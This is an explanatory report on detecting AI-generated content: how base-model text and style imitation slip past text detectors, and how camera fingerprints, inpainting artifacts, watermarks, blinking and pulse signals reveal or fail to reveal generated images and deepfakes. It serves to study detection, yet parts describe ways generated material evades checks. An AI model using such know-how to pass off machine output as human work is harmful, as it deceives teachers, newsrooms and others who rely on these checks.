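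| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and for openings written by AI. Nobody had altered the base models' text or trained the models to evade a detector. The percentages are average scores, not the share of texts that passed as human, but with an average of 98.8%, Pangram can have confidently called very few of the texts AI.

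Differences in length or subject could have influenced these scores. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled for both in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. Using several pairs of base models and their post-trained counterparts, they gave both models in a pair the same human-written opening and compared their continuations with the human author's own. The openings came from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one.

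Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The gap was largest for the detectors that were most accurate in a separate check. The one exception was Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector that tests whether a text is more probable than slightly modified versions of itself. Anand and colleagues consider it unreliable because it also flagged human texts more often.

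Base models sometimes fall into repetition or nonsense, so Anand and colleagues filtered out such continuations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 help select sound ones. They think this makes the comparison more conservative. The 9.2% therefore applies to base-model text that somebody might want to use, and the rate for unfiltered text could differ.

These figures change how strongly a "human" verdict suggests that a person wrote the text. If a detector never flags human text, the likelihood ratio of a "human" verdict is 1 divided by the share of machine texts it misses. If the text was equally likely to be human or machine-written before the test, this ratio also gives the odds that it is human after the verdict.

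| Detector | Source of the machine text | Machine texts not flagged | Likelihood ratio | "Human" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Post-trained models | 1.5% | 67 | 99% |
| Pangram | Base models | 90.8% | 1.1 | 52% |
| GPTZero | Post-trained models | 15.5% | 6.5 | 87% |
| GPTZero | Base models | 97.1% | 1.03 | 51% |

If the alternative to a human author is a base model, a "human" verdict from either detector is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. An "AI" verdict is still strong evidence of machine writing, since the detectors rarely give it to human text.

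### Why this is inheritance

The Llama and Qwen base models acquired human-like statistics from human training text, not because their developers were trying to fool GPTZero. Post-training then largely masked these statistics with a different style, which the detectors learned to recognise. The difference they detected had seemed to be a permanent one between human and machine writing, but it was largely between human writing and the writing of assistants.

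Xu and colleagues also found that models wrote slightly more human-looking continuations after a human sentence than after an AI one. The detectors did not receive the opening sentences, so the models must have carried some of those sentences' characteristics into the new text.

Alternatively, the detectors may have accepted base-model text because they had seen little of it in training, not because it resembles human text. Trained detectors do perform worse on unfamiliar text. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained a separate detector for each combination of seven language models, six prompting methods and four kinds of text. The detectors were almost perfect on the kind of data they had trained on and much worse on other kinds, even though post-trained models had written all of the AI texts.

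A measurement that Anand and colleagues made without a detector suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. They compared each continuation with a large collection of publicly available text from before 2023. For each word in the continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the collection, and averaged the lengths. If a whole five-word text occurs in the collection, the runs are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long, averaging 3. If only its first two words and its last three occur as phrases, the runs are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 words long, averaging 1.8.

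In all five kinds of text, human continuations overlapped most with the collection, followed by base-model continuations and then post-trained ones. The share of words in matching runs of ten words or more gave the same order. The difference was weaker for opinion pieces. Shared phrases are a narrow measure of how human a text is. Some of the human passages may also be in the collection, which would raise their score, but this cannot explain why base models overlapped more than post-trained ones, since both wrote new text from the same openings.

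Base models' overlap is also lower than people's, so a better detector might be able to catch them. Small differences at each token add up over a page, as the total variation bound allows, and a detector trained on plenty of base-model text might find evidence that GPTZero and Pangram miss. Such training would also help to separate the two explanations. The main obstacle would be unfamiliarity if detection rose a lot, and resemblance to human text if it rose only a little.

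### The style that post-training adds

Post-training uses a much narrower set of texts than the first stage of training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer. Anand and colleagues note that these examples and ratings favour text that is helpful, polished and well structured. A Pangram blog post calls the result the "Annotator Consensus Dialect".

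In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that instruction-tuned models write dense text with many nouns, even when the prompt asks them to match informal speech. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that the language models in that study used present participial clauses, such as "walking home" in "Walking home, she saw a fox", at two to five times the human rate. Instruction-tuned models differed most from human writing.

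None of these habits identifies an assistant in every setting. Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features and checked whether changes in them explained when their detectors failed. Some features, such as passive voice or the share of short sentences, were strongly related to accuracy in particular settings, but no feature was strongly related to it in every setting. A detector trained on one assistant's product reviews may therefore rely on different habits from one trained on another assistant's news articles.

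Assistants from different companies resemble one another. Goedecke argues in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated* that no voice is common to all language models, because each takes its voice from its training data, but that RLHF and similar tuning push the strongest assistants towards the same tone. Differences between companies remain. Masrour and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Pangram's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a text. The classifier's accuracy at identifying which of six model families had written a text reached 91%, compared with 17% for guessing. Pangram's network had received no labels for the model families, so it must have learned the differences between them while learning to separate human from AI text.

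### Human-like sentences in assistant text

Post-training does not change every sentence. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that occur in both the human and the machine-written texts of four datasets. They found some in every dataset, though the shares were generally small. Most were typical stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your letter", or conventional statements of fact. Exact matches give only a lower limit on the share of human-like sentences, since a sentence can be human-like without having an identical copy in a small dataset.

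Such sentences add length without adding evidence. Suppose a share α of a machine text's sentences follows the human distribution, and the rest follow a distribution at a total variation distance of δ from it. According to Wu and colleagues, the number of independent sentences that the best possible detector needs for a given AUC then grows in proportion to:

1 / ((1 − α)² δ²)

If a fifth of the sentences are human-like, the detector needs about 1.6 times as much text as it would if none were. If four-fifths are, it needs 25 times as much.

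The matching sentences are weaker evidence of inheritance than the base-model results, because people and machines could both write "Thank you for your letter" without sharing any deeper statistics. They are more relevant to how people read a detector's report. GPTZero shows a probability for each sentence, and a teacher may be tempted to treat one highlighted sentence as proof. Wu and colleagues point out that single sentences often contain too little information to classify, so they study detection on whole paragraphs.

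### How well detection works on assistants

Detector makers can reply that base models hardly matter in practice. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so a student cannot simply ask it for an essay on the causes of the First World War. Goedecke guesses that 99% of users will use ChatGPT or Claude, in which case recognising the style of assistants is enough to catch most AI-written essays.

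In *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026), Pangram describes detection as identifying an author, and argues that a model remains a single author with recognisable habits however well it writes. The company rejects the idea that detection must fail as the statistical distance between human and AI writing shrinks. But author identification is subject to the same mathematical limit, because a model that matched the human distribution exactly would have no habits to recognise. The argument is still plausible for assistants, whose developers are not trying to match that distribution. Pangram itself attributes their habits to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train them to write helpful, clear and readable text, so its reasoning doesn't cover base models, which lack that training.

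The best evidence for the defenders comes from Epoch AI, which tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, in the versions available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022 and therefore before ChatGPT. The AI texts came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each author, each model saw five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, then wrote another piece on the same topic from a short, plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 style imitations and 297 passages from plain prompts.

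| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI passages missed | Style imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

With plain prompts, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text, and two of them flagged no human text. This is much better than Goedecke feared. He calculated that if 10% of essays are AI-written and a detector is right 90% of the time on both human and AI essays, only half of the essays it flags are by AI. With no errors in 495 independent human passages, the actual false alarm rate would probably be below 0.6%. If a detector had a 0.6% false alarm rate and caught 99% of AI essays, about 95% of its flags would be correct.

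The passages were not fully independent, however, because each author supplied five. Counting only the 99 authors, the false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate only 79% of the flags would be correct. Successful published authors are also not typical of the people schools test. Pangram says its newest version makes only one mistake in 24,000 documents, The Decoder reports. A test with 495 human passages is far too small to check a rate that low.

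The style imitations were harder to detect, mainly because of the scientific passages. Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations but only 1% of those in fiction, and the other two detectors showed the same pattern. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. This may be because the dense, noun-heavy prose of assistants is already close to how scientists write, so a few examples are enough to hide the remaining difference. Epoch AI also counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

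Epoch AI calls style imitation an evasion method, which fits a student who pastes in old essays to get past a detector. A company that asks an assistant to follow its house style, or a blogger who wants a draft in a familiar voice, uses the same kind of prompt without thinking about detectors. Their text also picks up human features from the input. A detector analyses only the finished text, which doesn't show why the writer supplied the examples.

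Developers' choices in post-training will affect how long plainly prompted text remains easy to catch. Xu and colleagues leave open whether post-training inevitably leaves traces that detectors can find, or whether only current methods do. Users complain about assistants' uniform style, so developers have a commercial reason to vary it. If they succeed, detectors could miss more text from ordinary prompts as well, even without anyone trying to evade them.

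## Can missing camera traces show that an image was generated?

Cameras leave invisible marks in the photographs they take. The best-studied mark is the sensor fingerprint, or PRNU, a pattern caused by small flaws in the silicon that make some of the sensor's pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others. These differences barely change over the camera's lifetime.

*Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) introduced a test that identifies forged regions in a photograph by the absence of the camera sensor's noise pattern. The same reasoning seemed to apply to generated images, which never pass through a sensor. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) predicted that images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, "will not show the same camera-related marks" as photographs.

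### How the fingerprint test works

The test starts from a simple model of how a photo arises, which *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) writes as:

I = I₀ + I₀K + noise

I is the photo, and I₀ is the picture that a perfect sensor would have recorded. K is the fingerprint, with one small number for each pixel, and the last term covers all other noise. Because K multiplies the light, the fingerprint is stronger in bright areas. If a pixel is 1% too sensitive, its K is 0.01. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the flaw adds 2 where the brightness is 200, 0.2 where it is 20, and nothing in a black shadow. But the fingerprint also disappears in overexposed areas, where the pixels have reached their maximum.

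To find the fingerprint, an examiner first removes the scene. A denoising filter F estimates what the photo would look like without noise, and subtracting this estimate leaves the residual:

W = I − F(I)

The residual contains the fingerprint, random noise and some remains of the scene, especially around edges and in fine texture, where filters easily mistake detail for noise. In a single photo, the fingerprint is usually too weak to stand out. The examiner therefore combines the residuals of many photos from the same camera. Kirchner and Johnson (2019), in *SPN-CNN*, give the standard estimate, calculated separately for each pixel:

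K̂ = sum of (W × I) / sum of I²

Suppose a pixel has a K of 0.01 and a brightness of 100 in every photo, so the fingerprint adds 1. If the random noise is typically about 5, it hides the fingerprint in any one photo. Averaging 100 photos reduces the noise to about 0.5, while the fingerprint stays at 1. The formula gives more weight to photos in which the pixel is bright, because they contain more of the fingerprint. Pictures of a clear sky or a blank wall work best, since they leave little of the scene in the residual.

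Finally, the examiner calculates the correlation between K̂ and the residual of the questioned photo. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In 400-by-400-pixel crops from ten mobile devices, Kirchner and Johnson found typical correlations of 0.02 to 0.07 with the right camera's fingerprint and about 0.00001 with the wrong one.

The crop has 160,000 pixels. If the noise in different pixels is independent, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√160,000, or 0.0025, and a correlation of 0.05 is twenty times that. In a crop of 64 by 64 pixels, chance typically produces about 0.016, and 0.05 is only about three times that. The test is therefore far more reliable for a whole photo than for a small part of one.

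*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) covered more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. *PRNU-Bench* (2025) still describes the sensor fingerprint as among the most reliable traces of an individual device.

### Camera-like noise and one camera's noise

People often confuse the claim that a suspicious image has no camera-like noise with the claim that it matches no known camera. Noise is camera-like if its statistics, such as its strength and how it changes with brightness, resemble those of noise from a camera. Matching an image to a known camera requires finding the exact noise pattern of that camera's sensor in the image.

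Anyone can check an image for camera-like noise without having the camera. But Verdoliva warns that the strength of the noise alone is not very informative and can easily mislead. Generators can also learn to reproduce camera-like noise from their training photographs, and noise in a genuine photo may be artificial. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) studies a pattern that Apple's software adds to portrait-mode photos.

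A generator has no comparable way to learn one sensor's pattern. Suppose its training photos come from 10,000 cameras. At any pixel, some of the sensors are slightly too sensitive and others not sensitive enough, and the model can't predict one camera's value from another's. The cameras do share the typical size of these differences, so a generator that matched its training data perfectly would add noise of the right strength to each image, but in a new pattern each time that matches no real camera. Developers also crop and shrink photos before training, so the pixels of two photos from the same camera may no longer line up.

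Matching an image to a camera is much stronger evidence, but the examiner needs the camera or a set of photos from it. Lukáš and colleagues used 300 photos per camera and recommended more than 50. In *Photo Forensics*, Farid (2015) considers 10 to 20 enough for a reliable estimate of the camera's fingerprint. A newsroom that receives an anonymous picture has neither the camera nor the photos. Suppose it keeps the fingerprints of 1,000 cameras, and one genuine submission in 10,000 comes from one of them. Then 99.99% of genuine submissions match none of those cameras, and generated images don't match any either. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the lack of a match is almost no evidence that an image was generated.

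Missing camera traces are more informative when somebody names the camera. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that a residual that does not correlate with the supposed camera's fingerprint can be evidence of manipulation. Suppose that 95% of genuine photos match their own camera, that generated images never do, and that the picture was equally likely to be real or generated before the test. If it does not match the phone that its sender hands over, the probability that it was generated is about 95%. A match would be strong evidence that the phone took the picture, unless someone had deliberately copied the fingerprint into it, an attack that *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) examines. If the camera also signed the file when it took the photo, the newsroom can check the signature separately.

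An examiner who has several pictures, supposedly from one unknown camera, can also compare their residuals with one another. Verdoliva describes methods that group images by a shared fingerprint. But a generator can leave its own pattern in all its images, so a shared pattern suggests a common source without showing that the source is a camera.

A genuine photo can also fail to match its own camera because of the software that processed it. In *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines*, Joshi, Korus and colleagues (2020) developed unprocessed image files from four cameras with up to 13 programs, three of which were neural networks, and estimated each camera's fingerprint separately for each program. Each camera's fingerprints came from the same exposures, so they should have been nearly identical, but their average correlation was only 0.38. For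 two Nikon cameras, the fingerprints from two of the programs did not match those from any other program, probably because these programs slightly shifted or distorted the picture.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often small patches of a photo still matched the camera's fingerprint when the threshold allowed 0.5% false matches. Using different software for the fingerprint and the photo lowered the share of correct matches by 17 percentage points on average, and by more for neural networks. With large patches, conventional software had little effect, but neural networks still lowered the match rate. If processing lowered the match rate in the phone example from 95% to 78%, a failed match would make the picture only 82% likely to be generated. Phones now use neural networks to process many of their pictures, so the lack of a match may be weaker evidence than it was when researchers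 designed the test.

### What happens to the fingerprint when someone edits a photo

An edited photo keeps its camera's fingerprint wherever the editor hasn't changed the pixels. If someone replaces 4% of a photo, the whole image's correlation with the fingerprint falls by only about 4%, for example from 0.050 to 0.048, and the photo still clearly matches its camera. The match shows that most of the image came from that sensor, but not that a particular face or object did.

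Lukáš and colleagues therefore tested individual regions. They classified a region as forged unless it correlated with the camera's fingerprint so strongly that a region without the fingerprint would do so less than once in a thousand times. This rule identified the forged region in all six of their test images. But it also classifies a genuine region as forged if the region is too dark, too bright or too finely textured to show the fingerprint. To guard against this, they ran the same test on 200 similar regions elsewhere in the photo, all of which should pass as genuine.

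AI editing can remove the fingerprint from regions that nobody meant to change. In inpainting, a user marks part of a photo and a generator fills it with new content. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) studies how detectors respond to such edits, using 30,000 sets of three images: an original photo, an inpainted version, and the inpainted version with the original pixels put back outside the marked area. The researchers saved all three in the same way so that detectors could not rely on differences in JPEG compression.

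Many inpainting programs pass the whole photo through the generator's autoencoder, even if the user wants to change only a nose. In the Stable Diffusion family, the autoencoder compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a code of 16,384 numbers. This code can describe a blue sky briefly because neighbouring pixels are alike, but the sensor's fingerprint has 262,144 separate values, one for each pixel, that cannot be predicted from one another. The code therefore does not record whether the sensor made each pixel slightly too bright or too dark. The decoder fills in the average of the possibilities, as it does with uncertain textures, which removes the fingerprint.

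Nebioglu and colleagues prove that this weakens fine detail in the frequencies where sensor noise dominates, provided that the code contains almost none of the noise. They acknowledge that this condition is empirical and not guaranteed, but their measurements are consistent with it. Standard inpainting destroyed the correlation with the camera's fingerprint even outside the marked area. Where the original pixels were put back, the correlation necessarily returned to exactly its old value because the pixels were the same.

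They then varied the generated content and the background separately to find out which of them a detector was using. These are the results for one detector that had been highly accurate on standard inpainting:

| Image | Contains generated content | Background went through the autoencoder | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | No | No | 1% |
| Photo passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91% |
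| Inpainted photo with the real content put back in the marked area | No | Yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted photo with the original background | Yes | No | 11% |

The detector was reacting almost entirely to the autoencoder. It flagged photos that contained nothing generated, and it accepted most photos that contained a generated object on an original background. Two commercial services had a similar weakness. On standard inpainting, Hive was 91% accurate and Sightengine 93%, but accuracy was only about 55% when the background was original, compared with 50% for guessing.

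Photos of this kind are common because ordinary editing software produces them. Passing a whole image through an autoencoder slightly damages it, so several popular programs can keep the original pixels outside the edit. When Nebioglu and colleagues tested the detector on unmodified output from Adobe Photoshop's Generative Fill, its accuracy was 58%. Someone who removes a lamp post from a holiday photo with such a tool gets an image with a real sensor fingerprint nearly everywhere, even if they know nothing about fingerprints or detectors. The fingerprint comes from the input photo, just as the pulse in a face-swapped video comes from the input video.

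In another experiment, Nebioglu and colleagues replaced the noise in inpainted photos with artificial noise that had realistic statistics. The detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 83%, far less than the fall to 55% with the original background. They conclude that imitating the statistics is not enough, because it does not reproduce the camera's own pattern or the traces of earlier JPEG compression. But this detector had no reference fingerprints, so it cannot have checked for a particular camera's pattern, although the artificial noise would have failed a fingerprint test. It may instead have detected that fine detail of the scene was still missing, since adding noise does not bring back the texture of grass or hair.

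They also expect fingerprint methods to fail when an edited photo keeps its original background. They are right about a single test of the whole image, but an examiner with access to the camera can test the photo region by region. Kirchner and Johnson did this for 55 manipulated photos from one camera, using windows of 64 by 64 pixels. The AUC for telling altered pixels from unaltered ones was 0.75 with a standard denoising filter and 0.82 with a neural network trained to extract that camera's fingerprint. Both methods did much better than guessing, but neither is reliable enough to settle whether a small detail is genuine.

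### Exposure and the frequency spectrum

Two older cues required no access to a camera. In 2018, McCloskey and Albright proposed one of them, a lack of over- and under-exposed pixels. Photographs often contain a white sky or a black shadow where the sensor reached its limit. GANs of the time repeatedly rescaled the values inside the network, which made such pixels rarer in their images. This cue might have complemented the fingerprint test, which cannot work in over- or under-exposed areas.

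However, many genuine photos are evenly lit and have few such pixels, so their absence was never strong evidence about a single image. Nothing permanently prevented generators from producing them, either. White skies and black shadows are common in training photographs and, unlike a sensor's pattern, look much the same from one camera to the next, so a generator without that rescaling can learn them like any other part of a scene.

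The other cue was an abnormal frequency spectrum. In photographs, the strength of the signal falls fairly smoothly from coarse shapes to fine texture. The steps that enlarge the image in a GAN distort this decline at the fine end. In *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), Durall and colleagues proposed detecting generated images by this distortion.

In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021), Chandrasegaran and colleagues showed that GANs can largely avoid this distortion. They slightly changed the last enlarging step of several GANs, and the images then had a spectrum much like that of photographs. A detector that relied on the distortion no longer recognised them as generated. The distortion, which had seemed to be a general limit of such networks, came from one replaceable component, so it was not a necessary result of generating an image.

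Images from newer generators also have an abnormal spectrum, but mainly because of the autoencoder. Nebioglu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate standard inpainted images from the originals using only the spectrum of the background, with an AUC of 0.94. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the change in the spectrum, and the diffusion process for less than 2%. A real photo that has passed through an autoencoder therefore shows nearly the same abnormality.

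The abnormality is also getting weaker as autoencoders improve. For standard inpainting with four systems, Nebioglu and colleagues compared how much each one changed the background with how accurately the same detector recognised its output:

| System | How it represents the image | Change to the background | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Code with 4 values per cell | 2.41 | 95% |
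| Stable Diffusion XL | Code with 4 values per cell | 2.18 | 92% |
| FLUX.1 | Code with 16 values per cell | 1.63 | 88% |
| RePaint | Pixels, without an autoencoder | 0 | 55% |

These figures cover only one detector and partly edited photos, and the newest system in the table dates from 2024, so they do not show how well spectral cues work on images generated entirely by a 2026 model. They do support Nebioglu and colleagues' prediction that edits by newer models that work directly on pixels will be harder to detect than edits by FLUX.1, even if the model redraws the whole background. If the prediction is right, a spectral gap will have closed for a second time because developers wanted sharper pictures.

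### Stock-agency watermarks in generated images

The most obvious marks that generated images inherit from training data are visible watermarks. Stock-photo agencies print their names across the preview images on their websites so that people have to pay for a clean copy. A viewer would normally assume that a picture with such a watermark came from the agency. But soon after Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, users began to get generated images marked "Getty Images" or "iStock".

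Getty Images, which owns iStock, sued the company behind the model. According to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the technical experts for the two sides agreed that Stable Diffusion produces what looks like a Getty watermark, often distorted, because its training images included pictures with that watermark. They thought that the model must have been trained on many different watermarked pictures, because training repeatedly on only one would have made it memorise the whole picture and not just the mark.

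Users had not asked for the watermarks. One requested a "photo of two girls hugging" and got a Getty mark. Another requested a Japanese temple garden with blossoming trees and reported that about half of the images had something like Getty's grey stamp, even after the user gave an instruction to leave out text. Both requests were text only, so the watermarks cannot have come from an input image.

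Getty's watermark is easier for a generator to learn than a sensor fingerprint because its lettering is the same on photos from many cameras and is large enough to survive the autoencoder's compression. A sensor's fingerprint occurs only in one camera's photos, and compression removes it. By the same reasoning, a generator trained on signed paintings should sometimes put a signature-like scrawl in the corner, but it is unlikely to reproduce the brushwork of a painter who appears in the data only once.

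Developers can also remove features that a model has inherited from its training data. From version 1.2, the developers of Stable Diffusion left out training images that a filter judged more than 50% likely to have a watermark. The filter missed some, and versions 1.2 to 2.1 still produced Getty's marks. Before the release of Stable Diffusion XL, staff discussed in an internal chat how awkward it would be to launch a new model that produced Getty watermarks, and worked on removing them from the training data. Getty's side later made 2,600 attempts to obtain watermarks from XL and version 1.6, with prompts designed to produce them, and got none. Further experiments produced one from XL and three from version 1.6. The marks became rare because the developers had cleaned the data, so whether generated images have such marks depends on a company's choices as much as on how capable its models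 are.

Neither side established how often ordinary users got a watermark. Many of Getty's prompts were captions from its own website, and the experts agreed the results probably overstated the problem. The defendant, Stability AI, took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of users' requests and ran them on four versions, with 4,000 requests for each. None of the images had a watermark, even though versions 1.4 and 2.1 were known to produce them. If the prompts were a fair sample, fewer than about 0.3% of users' prompts would lead to a watermark. But both experts thought the collection might contain too many requests from artists, and the defendant's own expert said the test probably understated the rate.

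The court had to decide only whether particular versions infringed Getty's trade marks. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court found that the first versions infringed the iStock mark and version 2.1 infringed the Getty mark, but it found no infringement by XL or version 1.6. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that the judge called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

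A watermark's condition is more informative than its presence. An agency's software prints the agency's name correctly every time, while Stable Diffusion often garbled the letters. A distorted Getty watermark is therefore good evidence that the image was generated, even though the model learned the mark from real photographs.

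## Do synthetic faces and voices lack a pulse, a blink or a breath?

Stable Diffusion produced Getty's watermark because many of its training images contained it. By contrast, people in early deepfakes rarely blinked because few of the training images showed closed eyes.

### Blinking

People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues used these figures in 2018 to estimate that about 7.5% of photographs taken at random moments would show someone blinking. The share is much lower among published photographs, because people rarely post pictures in which their eyes are shut.

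In *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, Lyu explains that a face-swap program analyses one person's facial movements and then synthesises another person's face making similar ones. If the training pictures never show the second person with closed eyes, the program has no example of what to draw when the first person blinks. The finished video could therefore lack blinks even when the person in the original footage blinked normally.

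Li and colleagues built a detector that crops each frame to the eyes and uses a neural network to classify them as open or closed. The network also uses earlier frames, since an eye that has started to close will probably be closed in the next frame. Its AUC of 0.99 is for telling closed eyes from open ones. For telling fake videos from real ones, Lyu gives a detection rate of over 95% but no false alarm rate.

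A missing blink is stronger evidence of a fake in a longer clip. If blinks came at random moments, a person who blinks 17 times a minute would go six seconds without blinking 18% of the time, but 30 seconds only 0.02% of the time. Li and colleagues illustrated their test with a fake in which nobody blinked for six seconds, which would not be unusual in genuine footage. People also blink less while reading, perhaps 4.5 times a minute (the paper prints "second", evidently by mistake). At that rate, they would go 30 seconds without blinking 11% of the time. Li and colleagues noted that politicians are probably often reading on film, so the test would be least reliable for some of the people forgers most want to imitate.

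The cue soon became much less useful. *Detecting Fake Videos* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a report that Lyu's team received anonymous emails a few weeks after posting a draft of the paper. The emails linked to deepfakes in which people blinked more normally. The makers of those videos may have read the draft and set out to evade the test.

Other developers, for their own reasons, had already made generated faces blink. A month before the blink paper appeared, *End-to-End Speech-Driven Facial Animation with Temporal GANs* (2018) described a system that turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of a person who talks and blinks.

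*Realistic Speech-Driven Facial Animation with GANs* (Vougioukas, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) explains that earlier speech-driven systems produced still faces because developers trained them to match the pixels of a real video frame by frame. The timing of blinks cannot be predicted from a speaker's voice, so a generator that blinked at the wrong moment was penalised twice, once for the blink it added and once for the one it missed. It could lower its expected error by keeping the eyes open, much as a decoder can lower its error by blurring grass it cannot reproduce exactly.

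Vougioukas and colleagues added a stream of smoothly varying random numbers, which the generator could use to time movements that the voice does not determine. They also added a second network, trained to tell real video sequences from generated ones. This network would easily recognise a face that never blinks, so the generator had to learn to blink to pass as real. The researchers mentioned the blink test, but their stated aim was realism, because a face without expressions unsettles viewers. *Identity-Preserving Realistic Talking Face Generation* (2020) describes another system, trained to match how often and for how long people blink in real videos.

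In a later article that The Good Men Project republished, Lyu wrote that the latest deepfakes had adapted to the blink test. The University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) also describes faulty blinking as a problem that generators no longer have. But *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) still lists missing, excessive and lopsided blinks as signs of a fake.

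Both descriptions can be accurate, because generators differ. *EmoFace* (2024) describes a model that animates three-dimensional faces from speech. The model did not blink on its own, partly because its training recordings rarely captured blinks. A separate controller therefore triggers a blink at random intervals and spreads it over 13 frames, or about a fifth of a second. The controller follows a rule rather than reproducing blinks from the recordings, and its purpose is to make the face look natural to viewers, not to evade detectors. A long clip without a single blink is still suspicious, but a normal blink is almost no evidence that a video is real.

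### How a camera can measure a pulse

Each heartbeat briefly increases the amount of blood in the skin. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin changes colour, too slightly for people to notice but enough for a camera to record. Remote pulse measurement, or rPPG, estimates heart rate from these changes.

Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) describe one such procedure in *Frontiers in Imaging*. Their program marks points on the face in every frame and connects them in a mesh of 918 triangles. It then warps each frame so that every triangle stays in the same place, because otherwise a nod could look like a change of colour. It averages the colour of the whole face and combines the red, green and blue values in a way that reduces the influence of lighting and skin tone. It then keeps only changes that repeat between 42 and 180 times a minute and finds the strongest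 frequency in each ten-second window.

A heart that beats 72 times a minute produces 12 cycles in a ten-second window. Shorter windows contain fewer cycles and give less precise estimates of heart rate. When researchers halved the window to five seconds, the spread of the errors tripled, from 1.4 to 4.2 beats per minute.

Lamps, cameras and video compression can also cause regular flicker, so the program measures two patches of the background and subtracts any flicker it finds there. In one recording, the background flickered about 150 times a minute. The real face showed both this flicker and a pulse of 59 beats a minute, and in a deepfake made from the recording, the flicker and the pulse were about equally strong. Without the background measurement, the program could easily have reported the flicker as the pulse.

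A program of this kind can report a heart rate for almost any video, since some frequency between 42 and 180 beats per minute will always be the strongest. The result is more credible if that frequency clearly stands out and stays steady from one window to the next. The best check is to compare it with a reading from a sensor on the person's body.

Pulse-based detectors usually do more than check for a plausible heart rate. FakeCatcher extracts pulse signals from three regions of the face, arranges them in an image-like map, and uses a neural network to classify the map as real or fake. DeepFakesON-Phys adapts a network designed to estimate heart rates so that it recognises deepfakes from both the appearance of the skin and its changes over time. Its reported AUC on a collection of face swaps was 0.999. The argument for both detectors was that face-swapping destroys the pulse, but a network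 trained this way may also learn differences unrelated to blood flow.

### The driver's pulse in face-swapped videos

To test that assumption, Seibold and colleagues needed fakes for which they knew the driver's actual pulse. Most public collections lack this information, so the team filmed twelve people in a studio with even lighting and a white background. They made 10 to 20 recordings of each person talking, reading or chatting with the supervisor. For some participants, they also recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, and the signal from an optical pulse sensor on the skin.

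They then swapped faces between pairs of participants. Their program has one encoder, which compresses a picture of a face, and two decoders, each of which reconstructs one person's face. To make a fake, the program compresses a frame of the first person and passes the result to the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression and head position. The researchers made 858 fakes this way and another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free tool for swapping faces in live video.

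The table compares the heart rates extracted from the videos with the sensor readings. For a fake, the sensor reading comes from the person in the driver video.

| Type of video | Average error in beats per minute | Average correlation with the heart rate in the driver video |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.80 | |
| Face swaps with the researchers' program | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| Face swaps with DeepFaceLive | 3.24 | 0.82 |

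The program measured the driver's heart rate almost as accurately from the first group of fakes as from the real recordings. This is hard to explain by chance. If resting heart rates were spread evenly between 60 and 90 beats per minute, two unrelated people's rates would differ by 10 on average.

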